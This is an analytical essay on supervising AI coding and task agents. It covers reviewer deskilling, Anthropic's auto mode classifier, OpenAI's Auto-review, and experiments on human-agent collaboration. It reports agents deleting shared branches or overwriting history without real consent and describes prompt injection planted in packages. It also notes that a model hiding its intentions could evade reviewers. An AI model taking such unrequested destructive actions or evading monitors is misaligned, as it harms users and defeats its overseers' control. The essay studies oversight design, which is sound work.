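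All of these effects are uncertain because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well, runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for the speed of finding errors, so the new display may have made people much faster or slightly slower. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which covers everything from a moderate loss to a large improvement. The interval for misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The real uncertainty about speed and confidence is probably greater, because the calculation treats several judgments by the same person as if they came from different people.

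A study would need roughly 140 wrong answers per display, rather than 24, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70%. Twelve people are enough to discover that reviewers get lost in a long record or trust a plausible process, but too few to show that a new design helps reviewers catch more errors. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays that would appear among busier people.

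### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Better displays help only if reviewers know enough to use them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose this knowledge by working with agents. They extend to agent supervisors Bainbridge's irony of automation, the worry that operators become less ready to take over.

The shop's employee might once have answered every complaint herself, and learned which supplier packed lamps badly and which customers tended to claim twice. If the agent now handles the ordinary cases, she sees only the strange ones, which are harder to judge, and she no longer has the daily practice that taught her what a normal case looks like. An employee hired next year may never get that practice.

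Supervisors can lose *situation awareness*, the grasp of what is going on at the moment, and they can also lose skill. An employee who returns from lunch to find an agent halfway through sixty refunds has lost situation awareness, but she can regain it by reading the record. Skill is lost more slowly and is harder to recover, because reading the record of today's refunds won't teach her how to recognise a fraudulent claim.

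The argument holds only if three things are true. First, skill has to matter for supervision, and the evidence that it does is fairly good. In the experiment with silent defects, advanced programmers fixed far more of them than beginners did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' still ended in success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work. But a model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse, so a session that was going well could have made its user look more expert.

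Second, leaving work to AI has to weaken the skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that looked for deskilling after exposure to AI among doctors who perform colonoscopies. It was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have affected the results. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone spots errors, and writing an essay isn't much like supervising an agent.

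Third, people who supervise agents would have to get worse at it over time. None of this evidence tests that directly. Mitchell and colleagues point to the developers' shortcuts and to their distance from code they hadn't written, but Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed each developer only once. A developer may skim because she has lost the ability to read code closely or because she is short of time. Struggling with an agent's code doesn't prove lost skill either, since developers have always struggled with their colleagues' code.

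Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. They add that agents improve faster than people can adjust. The first difference makes supervising an agent harder than using a search engine, but people might still learn to do it. The second reply is stronger, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next.

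So the deskilling argument is plausible but unproven for agents. To test it, a company could measure how many planted errors its staff catch without help, let a random half delegate their work to agents for six months, and then measure everyone again.

### Friction, rest and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the momentary loss of attention and the slower loss of skill. They recommend adding deliberate friction to keep reviewers thinking. The shop's employee might have to write down the refund she would give before she sees the agent's draft. If she writes $48 and the draft offers $40, she will notice the missing shipping fee. But she has then done most of the work herself, so the method makes sense for a $4,000 refund but not for a routine lamp refund. A lighter version is to ask the reviewer a question at the moment of approval, such as what assumption the decision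 rests on.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions of this kind on 214 people in Britain and the United States in the summer of 2025. Participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about the unstated assumptions behind the plan's steps. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

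People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically reliable, but neither differed reliably from the group that answered no questions. Doing both exercises didn't help measurably either, though participants rated the combination as more helpful than either one alone. Making people stop and think therefore isn't enough, because the wrong question can take up their time without directing them to the error.

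The trial's raw and adjusted results contradict each other. In the raw results, the people who examined assumptions were the most accurate of the four groups. But when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the same people had less than half the odds of a correct judgment compared with those who answered no questions (an odds ratio of 0.45). The adjusted analysis reverses the order of all four groups. It also shows people doing better on flawed work than on sound work, while the raw results show the opposite. A reversal this complete could mean that the analysis counted right answers as wrong and vice versa, in which case the questions about assumptions did help. The published results don't establish whether those questions are better than none.

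The evidence for friction is somewhat better in simpler decisions. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people were less likely to accept an AI system's wrong suggestions when they were forced to think about them than when they were given ordinary explanations. The versions that worked best also frustrated people the most, so a company that adds friction should expect its staff to look for a way around it.

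Friction doesn't relieve a reviewer's tiredness or build a new reviewer's skill. To reduce tiredness, Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. They draw on earlier research into vigilance and into boredom among people supervising several drones, and don't report a trial with AI agents. To maintain skill, they recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. In the shop, each employee might answer complaints unaided one morning a week. Rotation helps maintain skill only if it includes tasks done without AI, because an employee who moves from approving refunds to approving stock orders practises neither job.

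Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching reviewers for signs of inattention, such as approvals that get faster while proposals get more complicated. A manager could use this to decide when someone needs a break. They acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their behaviour to the measure. An employee who knows that quick approvals count against her can leave each proposal open for a minute while she reads something else. It would help more to stop rewarding her for the number of refunds she clears, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend.

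### Do experienced users look where it counts?

Anthropic interprets its data more hopefully. It argues that experienced users still oversee their agents, but watch for moments when they need to step in instead of approving every step. It takes their rising rate of interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. In its view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. It therefore advises governments against requiring people to approve every action, which it expects would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

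The later study of 400,000 sessions supports part of this. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Experts also delegated more at a time, with a typical prompt leading to about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices. Someone who focuses on the goal and leaves the details to the agent may be using their attention well, particularly if the details are easy to test.

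But these figures show where people made decisions, not whether they stepped in at the right moments. Anthropic offers other explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and the product starts new users on manual approval. Selection may also matter, since people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are another reason not to measure the quality of oversight by counting interventions. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this decline as a sign that the agent had earned more independence, and the rise in interventions among experienced customers as a sign of active supervision. Both interpretations may be right,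 in which case good oversight can accompany either a rise or a fall in interventions.

People also seem to be less involved in complicated work. For agents that Anthropic's business customers and other developers built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of all the actions were irreversible. To show that people focus on the actions that most need oversight, researchers would have to compare how often people stop harmful actions and harmless ones.

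The hopeful reading and the deskilling argument can both be right. An experienced developer can ignore routine commands because she has learned, by doing the work, which ones are dangerous. Anthropic's data suggests that she could lose some of her skill without much harm. Sessions with intermediate users reached verified success almost as often as sessions with experts (28–33% for all levels from intermediate up), while sessions with novices did so only 15% of the time. If skill explains that pattern, the greater danger is to newcomers who start with agents and never reach the intermediate level.

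Software is also a favourable case, because developers can run the code and see whether it works. The shop's employee can't run a test to find out whether a customer really received a broken lamp. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

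## Can a model take over routine approvals?

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, the classifier that outperformed Anthropic's testers answers most approval requests for the user. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described it as an optional research preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, explains the design. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug in the lamp shop's checkout page.

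| Tier | In the example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that can't change anything | Reading the page's code, searching for the bug | Runs at once |
| Edits inside the project | Rewriting the faulty lines | Runs at once, because the project's change history lets her review the edit later |
| Everything else | Running a script that updates the live order database | Goes to the classifier |

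The developer's own permission rules still apply in auto mode, except for very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. Auto mode suspends these because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model processes the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check runs only occasionally.

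At both stages, the classifier must determine what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent set about deleting the copies on the shared server. Auto mode would block that, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The classifier is also instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

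When the classifier blocks an action, the agent keeps working. It receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, runs with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the agent now continues without the blocked action.

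### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or what the tools return. Anthropic excluded the explanations because they could sway the classifier's decision. For example, an agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic excluded the tool results because a web page or file can contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

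Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The current version also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project.

If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up, because it doesn't see tool results. The problem would be worse for the shop's refund agent. The price of the lamp and the customer's complaint both reach the agent as tool results, so a classifier built this way would see a $400 refund but not the order showing that the lamp cost $40. The design suits programming, where the danger is often visible in the command itself.

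Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it runs steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### Blocking too much and too little

A classifier can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through, and making it stricter usually reduces the second error but increases the first. Anthropic measured how often harmless actions were blocked using 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. To measure how often dangerous actions got through, it collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

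| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but let through roughly five more of the 52 dangerous ones. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were overreaching, the full system would stop about 8 of them along with 40 harmless actions, so five in six of its blocks would be false alarms.

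False alarms are tolerable here because most of them only make the agent try again. They would be a serious nuisance if each one ended the session. At a rate of 0.4%, assuming independent errors, a session of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

False alarms also make it hard to judge the classifier by how often it blocks something. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the March error rate, false alarms alone would produce that figure if sessions averaged 26 actions. To tell the difference, Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

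The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. That interval assumes the 52 cases are typical, but they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed is therefore missing, and it may be harder for a model to notice too. Both rates are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by September 2026 the classifier normally ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

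In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

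The agent could settle many of these cases by asking the user a short question. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without asking for clarification, unless the user's prompt or a skill relies on such questions. This reduces interruptions, but it removes a chance to clear up the vague requests that cause most of the misses. A developer can protect herself by stating limits at the start. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks any attempt to send the code to the server until she lifts the ban. In a very long session, the software may condense the conversation and lose that message, so a permanent ban belongs in her permission rules.

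### Harm in flagged sessions

The main evidence about auto mode in real work is Anthropic's 2026 comparison of flagged sessions. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was 7 or more, but the rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

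Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends reviewing actions by hand when they affect important live systems. A developer who follows that advice does her riskiest work under manual approval, which raises that mode's rate of serious harm even if she reviews everything carefully. At Gusto, Vorwerck describes an engineer who works this way. But people may have given auto mode their longest jobs, which have more chances to go wrong.

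The comparison also covers only sessions that a safety system had flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of which involved serious harm. If the system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions its system flagged.

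A model used as the grader may also repeat the classifier's mistakes. To decide whether harm was unrequested, it has to judge what the user consented to, which is the judgment the classifier most often gets wrong. If the grader also treats "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history, it will miss some of the harm the classifier wrongly allowed, making auto mode look safer than it is. A sample graded by people who didn't know which mode each session had used would show how large the error is.

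A gap of this size is still what one would expect if auto mode worked, and it agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers, in which everyone faced the same kind of test. But to learn how much harm auto mode prevents, Anthropic would have to randomly assign modes to developers willing to use either one.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, an enclosed area where it can edit the project's files and run local commands but can't freely use the network or change other files. It normally asks the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers that request instead. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that the reviewer should be separate because training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle.

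In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review, the model reviewer, approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask the user. The sandbox therefore removed 93% of the possible prompts before any model review, and Auto-review reduced the remaining 720 to three.

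OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer normally sees tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can occasionally look something up. A reviewer like this could compare the $400 refund with the $40 order, but it would also read any misleading instructions that a customer had hidden in the complaint.

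A user can override a refusal, but the override allows only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again. The agent's current turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

Auto-review with GPT-5.4 Thinking stopped 90.3% of invented cases of overreach in tests. That figure isn't comparable with the 83% implied by Anthropic's miss rate, because Anthropic used real cases. Anthropic's classifier also did better on invented cases than on real ones, missing 5.7% of 1,000 made-up attempts to leak data. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% aren't necessarily errors, since users approve dangerous commands too.

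Auto-review does not check actions inside the sandbox, so an agent could delete a week's work in a folder where it has permission to write without any review. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could act there undetected, or write a request that looked harmless. People posing as attackers have found ways past both companies' reviewers, and neither company promises that its system is safe.

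The two companies now differ in their default settings. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, still advised people to start with ordinary approval requests for most tasks. Users of the desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could choose it. Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In August it had hoped to make auto mode the default for Enterprise customers within about a month, but in October it was still promising to email their administrators before making the change.

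### Where a person should still decide

The practical case for delegation is strong. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m., when nobody would have stayed up to approve its commands, and found three proposed code changes in the morning. For many users the realistic alternative is to turn the checks off, and a classifier that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a large improvement over no checks. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully.

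A developer also knows what she authorized, such as whether "clean up" included the shared server, while the classifier has to infer it. Most of the classifier's misses come from misjudged consent, so her review could help most there, provided that she reads the request.

Whether this is worth the developer's time depends on the stakes. If a command has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong and would then do $50,000 of damage, the expected loss without any check is $100. A classifier that misses 17% of such commands reduces it to $17. If the developer then spends $5 worth of time on review and catches half of what is left, she saves another $8.50, which is more than her time is worth. If she catches only 5%, roughly the testers' rate on commands the classifier missed, she saves less than a dollar. For a command that could do $500 of damage, even catching half wouldn't justify the $5.

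Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the customers in Vorwerck's article divide the work similarly. The Gusto engineer checks each tool call himself when working on the company's live infrastructure. The engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but he reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they show sensible ways to use the product rather than how most people use it.

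A user can keep such a checkpoint in auto mode by writing an *ask rule*, which makes Claude Code request her approval for a particular kind of command. According to Anthropic's documentation, checks run in order and the first matching rule decides, so her approval replaces the classifier's check instead of adding to it. If she approves commands without reading them, she is less protected than she would be without the rule. Ask rules therefore make sense for a few actions that she will read carefully, such as changes to the live database. For the most dangerous commands, a product should require both checks.

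Software teams are dividing the review of finished code in a similar way. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer can now approve changes from the maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library. The tool is modelled on Meta's tool for automatically accepting low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. People still review the risky changes.

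The Claude Code team looks for the least human review that doesn't increase the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). This works well for common, minor mistakes, which show up quickly in the figures, but poorly for rare disasters. A team that has accepted 1,000 changes without human review and had no incident can be 95% confident only that its incident rate is below about 0.3%. If it accepts 1,000 changes a week, it could still have about three incidents a week.

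## Does human involvement make an agent's work better?

A person improves an agent's work if she repairs more mistakes than she introduces. Whether she does depends partly on how good the agent already is. Suppose the agent alone gets a job right with probability *a*. The reviewer catches a share *d* of its mistakes and repairs a share *r* of those she catches, but she also spoils a share *h* of the work that was right. The two together are right with probability

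*a* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*) × *d* × *r*

The first part is the good work she doesn't spoil, and the second is the bad work she fixes. The table is for a reviewer who catches half the mistakes, fixes 80% of those and spoils 5% of the good work.

| Agent alone | Good work that survives | Bad work she rescues | Agent and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 16% | 73% |
| 80% | 76% | 8% | 84% |
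| 95% | 90.3% | 2% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 0.4% | 94.5% |

The same reviewer raises the weakest agent's accuracy by 13 points and lowers the 95% agent's by almost three. She makes no net difference when the agent is right 88.9% of the time, a threshold given by *d* × *r* / (*d* × *r* + *h*). With the 95% agent, accuracy would rise by 2.4 points if she spoiled half as much good work, but by only 2 if she caught every mistake instead of half of them.

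In practice the reviewer's rates also change with the agent. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, and people tend to miss rare ones. The mistakes it still makes may also be harder to spot. Experiments with weak agents therefore probably overstate how much the same reviewer would improve a strong agent's work.

The result also depends on the comparison. If an agent is right 60% of the time, a person working alone 85% and the two together 73%, the pair does better than the agent alone but worse than the person alone. Programming assistants have raised productivity in randomised trials, but those trials compared programmers with and without the tool, so they don't show whether the programmers improved on what the tool would have done alone.

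### Help from someone who knows more

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI, their Microsoft prototype, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, reading files and writing programs. One question asks for the check digit that an entry number in a botanical database would have if it were an ISBN. Magentic-UI's agents ran on GPT-4o. A *simulated user*, a language model playing the human, commented on the agents' plan, helped when they asked and gave its own answer if they finished without one.

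| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks where the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| o4-mini, a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with notes about the task | 51.9% | 10% |

Much of the best result came from the notes, which included a plan a person had written for solving the question and often the answer as well. Mozannar and colleagues told the simulated user to guide the agents without revealing the answer, and it revealed it in only 6% of the tasks where the agents reached an answer. But in 18% of all tasks, the final answer came from the simulated user. If all of those answers were right and the agents would have failed all of those tasks, they would account for most of the 21.6-point gain.

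The stronger model's help may have improved results no more than using that model for the whole job would have. When the agents themselves ran on o4-mini, without any user, they answered 42.5% of a separate set of GAIA questions correctly. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the matching scores suggest that a company with access to a better model should try it as the agent before using it as an adviser.

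The experiment didn't include a GPT-4o user without notes, so it doesn't show what supervision adds by itself. Mozannar and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. That may be true for users who already know how to find the answer, but users who gave the agent the question because they didn't know could help much less.

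But real users know their own preferences. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) had people and agents plan trips, write the related-work section of a research paper and analyse tables. Both could edit the shared work and send messages at any time. In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the user and had information about each task that the agent lacked, such as preferences left out of the original request.

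Agents that worked with this simulated user produced better results than agents working alone when they finished, but they often finished fewer jobs within the 30-step limit. The average score of GPT-4o's finished travel plans rose from 0.59 to 0.67, while the share of plans it finished fell from 87% to 74%. If unfinished plans count as zero, GPT-4o's average fell from 0.52 to 0.49, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.57 to 0.64. These figures are for agents with an extra planning step, in which the model first decided whether to act, send a message or wait. Without that step, GPT-4o did worse on data analysis with the simulated user than alone, even among finished jobs.

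Real people were more persistent, and the 99 who took part finished every job in 150 sessions with the GPT-4o agent. They preferred the joint result to an agent's solo work in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. With 50 sessions per task, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 79%. Users preferred the joint work even though communication broke down in 65% of the sessions, for instance because the agent kept working without telling the user what it was doing.

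The agent working alone received only the original request, so these comparisons measure the benefits of supervision and of extra information together. A traveller who had written down her budget and favourite museums at the start might have received an equally good plan without supervising the agent. People may also prefer a plan they helped to make.

How people and agents take turns can also matter. Shao and colleagues had 20 professional travel planners and data analysts use two versions of the same agent, one where the person and the agent had to alternate and one where either could act at any time. Seventy percent preferred the second version.

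### Stepping in during the job

Some of the largest gains came from an experiment in which people watched every step and could take over. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that shows the agent's next step for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, do some steps herself and hand the job back. Three of the researchers were the users, on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

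| Agent | Agent alone | Together | Steps by the person, when together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | 1.1 of 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 81% | 4.2 of 8.9 |

Working without an agent, the people completed 89% of the tasks and needed 9.9 steps on average. With GPT-4o, their completion rate was six percentage points higher and they took far fewer steps themselves. The six-point difference is less than two tasks out of 27, so it could easily be chance. The reduction in steps is clearer, although it leaves out the time people spent watching the agent. With the small Llama model, the completion rate was eight points lower than when people worked alone, and they still did almost half the steps themselves.

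If the three researchers never caused a task to fail that GPT-4o would have completed, they must have rescued about 90% of the tasks it would have failed. That is far above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. But the researchers were attentive, knew the tool well and could do most of the tasks themselves. Many of the agent's mistakes were also obvious, such as repeating an invalid action or opening the "Customers" page to look for an order. A tired employee facing subtler mistakes will do worse.

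More control doesn't necessarily improve the result. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a document editor in which a researcher and an agent write a plan together and assign each step to one of them. The researcher can run one step, correct its output and change the rest of the plan before continuing. Sixteen researchers tried it on open questions from their own projects and compared it with an ordinary chat window that used the same GPT-4o agent.

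People found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5. With Cocoa, they also spent 15% of the session working on outputs, compared with 3% in the chat, and less time just reading them. But the median usefulness rating was 3.5 for both, and the published results don't include a test of whether the answers were more accurate. It's still unclear whether people used their greater influence over the work to improve it.

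### When people spoil good work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people sometimes fixed an agent's work and sometimes made it worse. In the experiment, 248 people were given six simulated everyday tasks and an assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time. One group accepted whatever the assistant did. The other groups could edit its plan, approve or correct each action, or both. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

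| Task | Assistant's plan | No involvement | Edit the plan | Check each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm clock | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
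| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involvement helped when people could fix a specific mistake. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan sometimes split the step. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked each action could choose a different one.

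The alarm task shows the opposite effect. The plan was already right, and the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit it. To produce that drop, they must have spoiled at least 21% of the work that would otherwise have succeeded. Some of the harm may come from the software, which expected every main step to contain exactly one action, a rule that participants had only just learned. Most of the other differences between the groups, including those between the averages, are small enough to be due to chance.

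Being able to edit the plans didn't help participants judge which ones to trust either, and on the alarm task those who could edit did worse at this. Among participants who had to accept the plans as they were, 79–97% trusted each flawed plan. Those who could edit also found the work more demanding and more frustrating.

Interrupting an agent may throw it off course and spoil good work, even if nobody edits that work. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Intervention Paradox*, using a small model rather than a person as the supervisor. When the supervisor predicted that the agent was about to fail, it either undid the last action or warned the agent that failure was likely. Its predictions were good, rating a step from a failing run as riskier than a step from a successful run about 94% of the time.

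The interventions still did more harm than good on most tasks. On a set of factual questions that required several searches, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly alone and at most 38.5% with the supervisor. GLM-4.7 did not improve. The clearest improvement was on simulated household chores, where the weakest agent rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with the same arithmetic as above. They run an agent on the same tasks with and without the supervisor, and count the failures that turn into successes (*d* × *r* in this section's terms) and the successes that turn into failures (*h*). In a pilot on the household chores, the supervisor turned about 12% of failing runs into successes and 56% of successful runs into failures. At those rates, intervening helps overall only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time without the supervisor. It failed 89%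 of the time, so the supervisor was a net benefit.

They recommend running such a pilot on 50 tasks before deploying a supervisor, and a company could do the same with human reviewers. An agent that runs the same task twice may succeed once and fail once even without a supervisor, so chance inflates both rates, but the overall difference in success remains a fair estimate. People might also disrupt the agent less than this supervisor did, since it gave the agent no information about what was wrong or how to fix it.

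### Noticing a fault without being able to fix it

Even a reviewer who spots every mistake improves the work only if her feedback leads to repairs. In *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026), for example, a Claude-based agent wrote programs to build a three-dimensional scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. An evaluator who saw only the finished picture, not the code, described what was wrong with it.

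The researchers tried three levels of detail in the instructions, with ten attempts at each. None of the 30 attempts succeeded, because objects collided or overlapped every time. In the clearest case, the agent went round in a circle:

1. Its program checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Every tree touches the ground, so the program rejected every position until it ran out of time.
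2. The evaluator saw a picture without trees or cars and reported that they were missing.
3. The agent rewrote the placement code. The trees and cars appeared, but the new code no longer checked for collisions with the house, so some of them overlapped it.
4. The evaluator reported the overlap. The agent went back to checking against everything, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

The evaluator was right each time, but missing trees can have many causes, and the picture didn't show which one was responsible. When Wang and Wang added one instruction to leave the ground out of the collision check, the agent produced a correct scene within three rounds in all three tests.

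The contrast is less striking than it looks, because that instruction nearly gives away the solution and the earlier attempts stopped after two rounds. The study also had only one evaluator and one kind of task. Still, the difficulty is much the same as with the shop employee's $48 edit, which didn't show which rule she had in mind. Wang and Wang suggest showing the evaluator more than the result but less than all the code, such as the fact that the program had run out of time while placing the trees.

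### Compared with the better of the two

The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a person is right 70% of the time and an AI system 90%, a combined accuracy of 85% falls short by this standard, even though the AI system has improved the person's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

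People sometimes misreport this finding. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes the combinations as worse on average than either alone, which the meta-analysis doesn't support. In this example, being worse than either alone would mean scoring below 70%.

Results also varied widely around the average depending on the task. Human-AI combinations performed worse when the task was to make a decision and did relatively better when it was to create something. Combining the two helped when the person was better than the AI system at the start and hurt when the AI system was better. A summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the researchers work, also lists creative tasks with generative AI as a promising use.

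A plausible explanation for the difference between decisions and creative work is that a reviewer can only accept or reverse a yes-or-no decision, and to reverse the right ones she has to recognise when the system is wrong. Someone who reviews a travel plan can change the hotel and leave the rest alone. She also knows what she likes, and the system may not know that.

CowPilot only partly fits the finding about whether the person or the agent is better at the start. People working alone outperformed both agents, but working with an agent improved on their results only when it ran on GPT-4o, not Llama. Evidently, an agent can be weak enough to hinder the person working with it.

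Vaccaro and colleagues included studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so none of them tested an agent like those of late 2026. Newer agents outperform people on more tasks, and in the studies, when the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. But people can now contribute in more ways than accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

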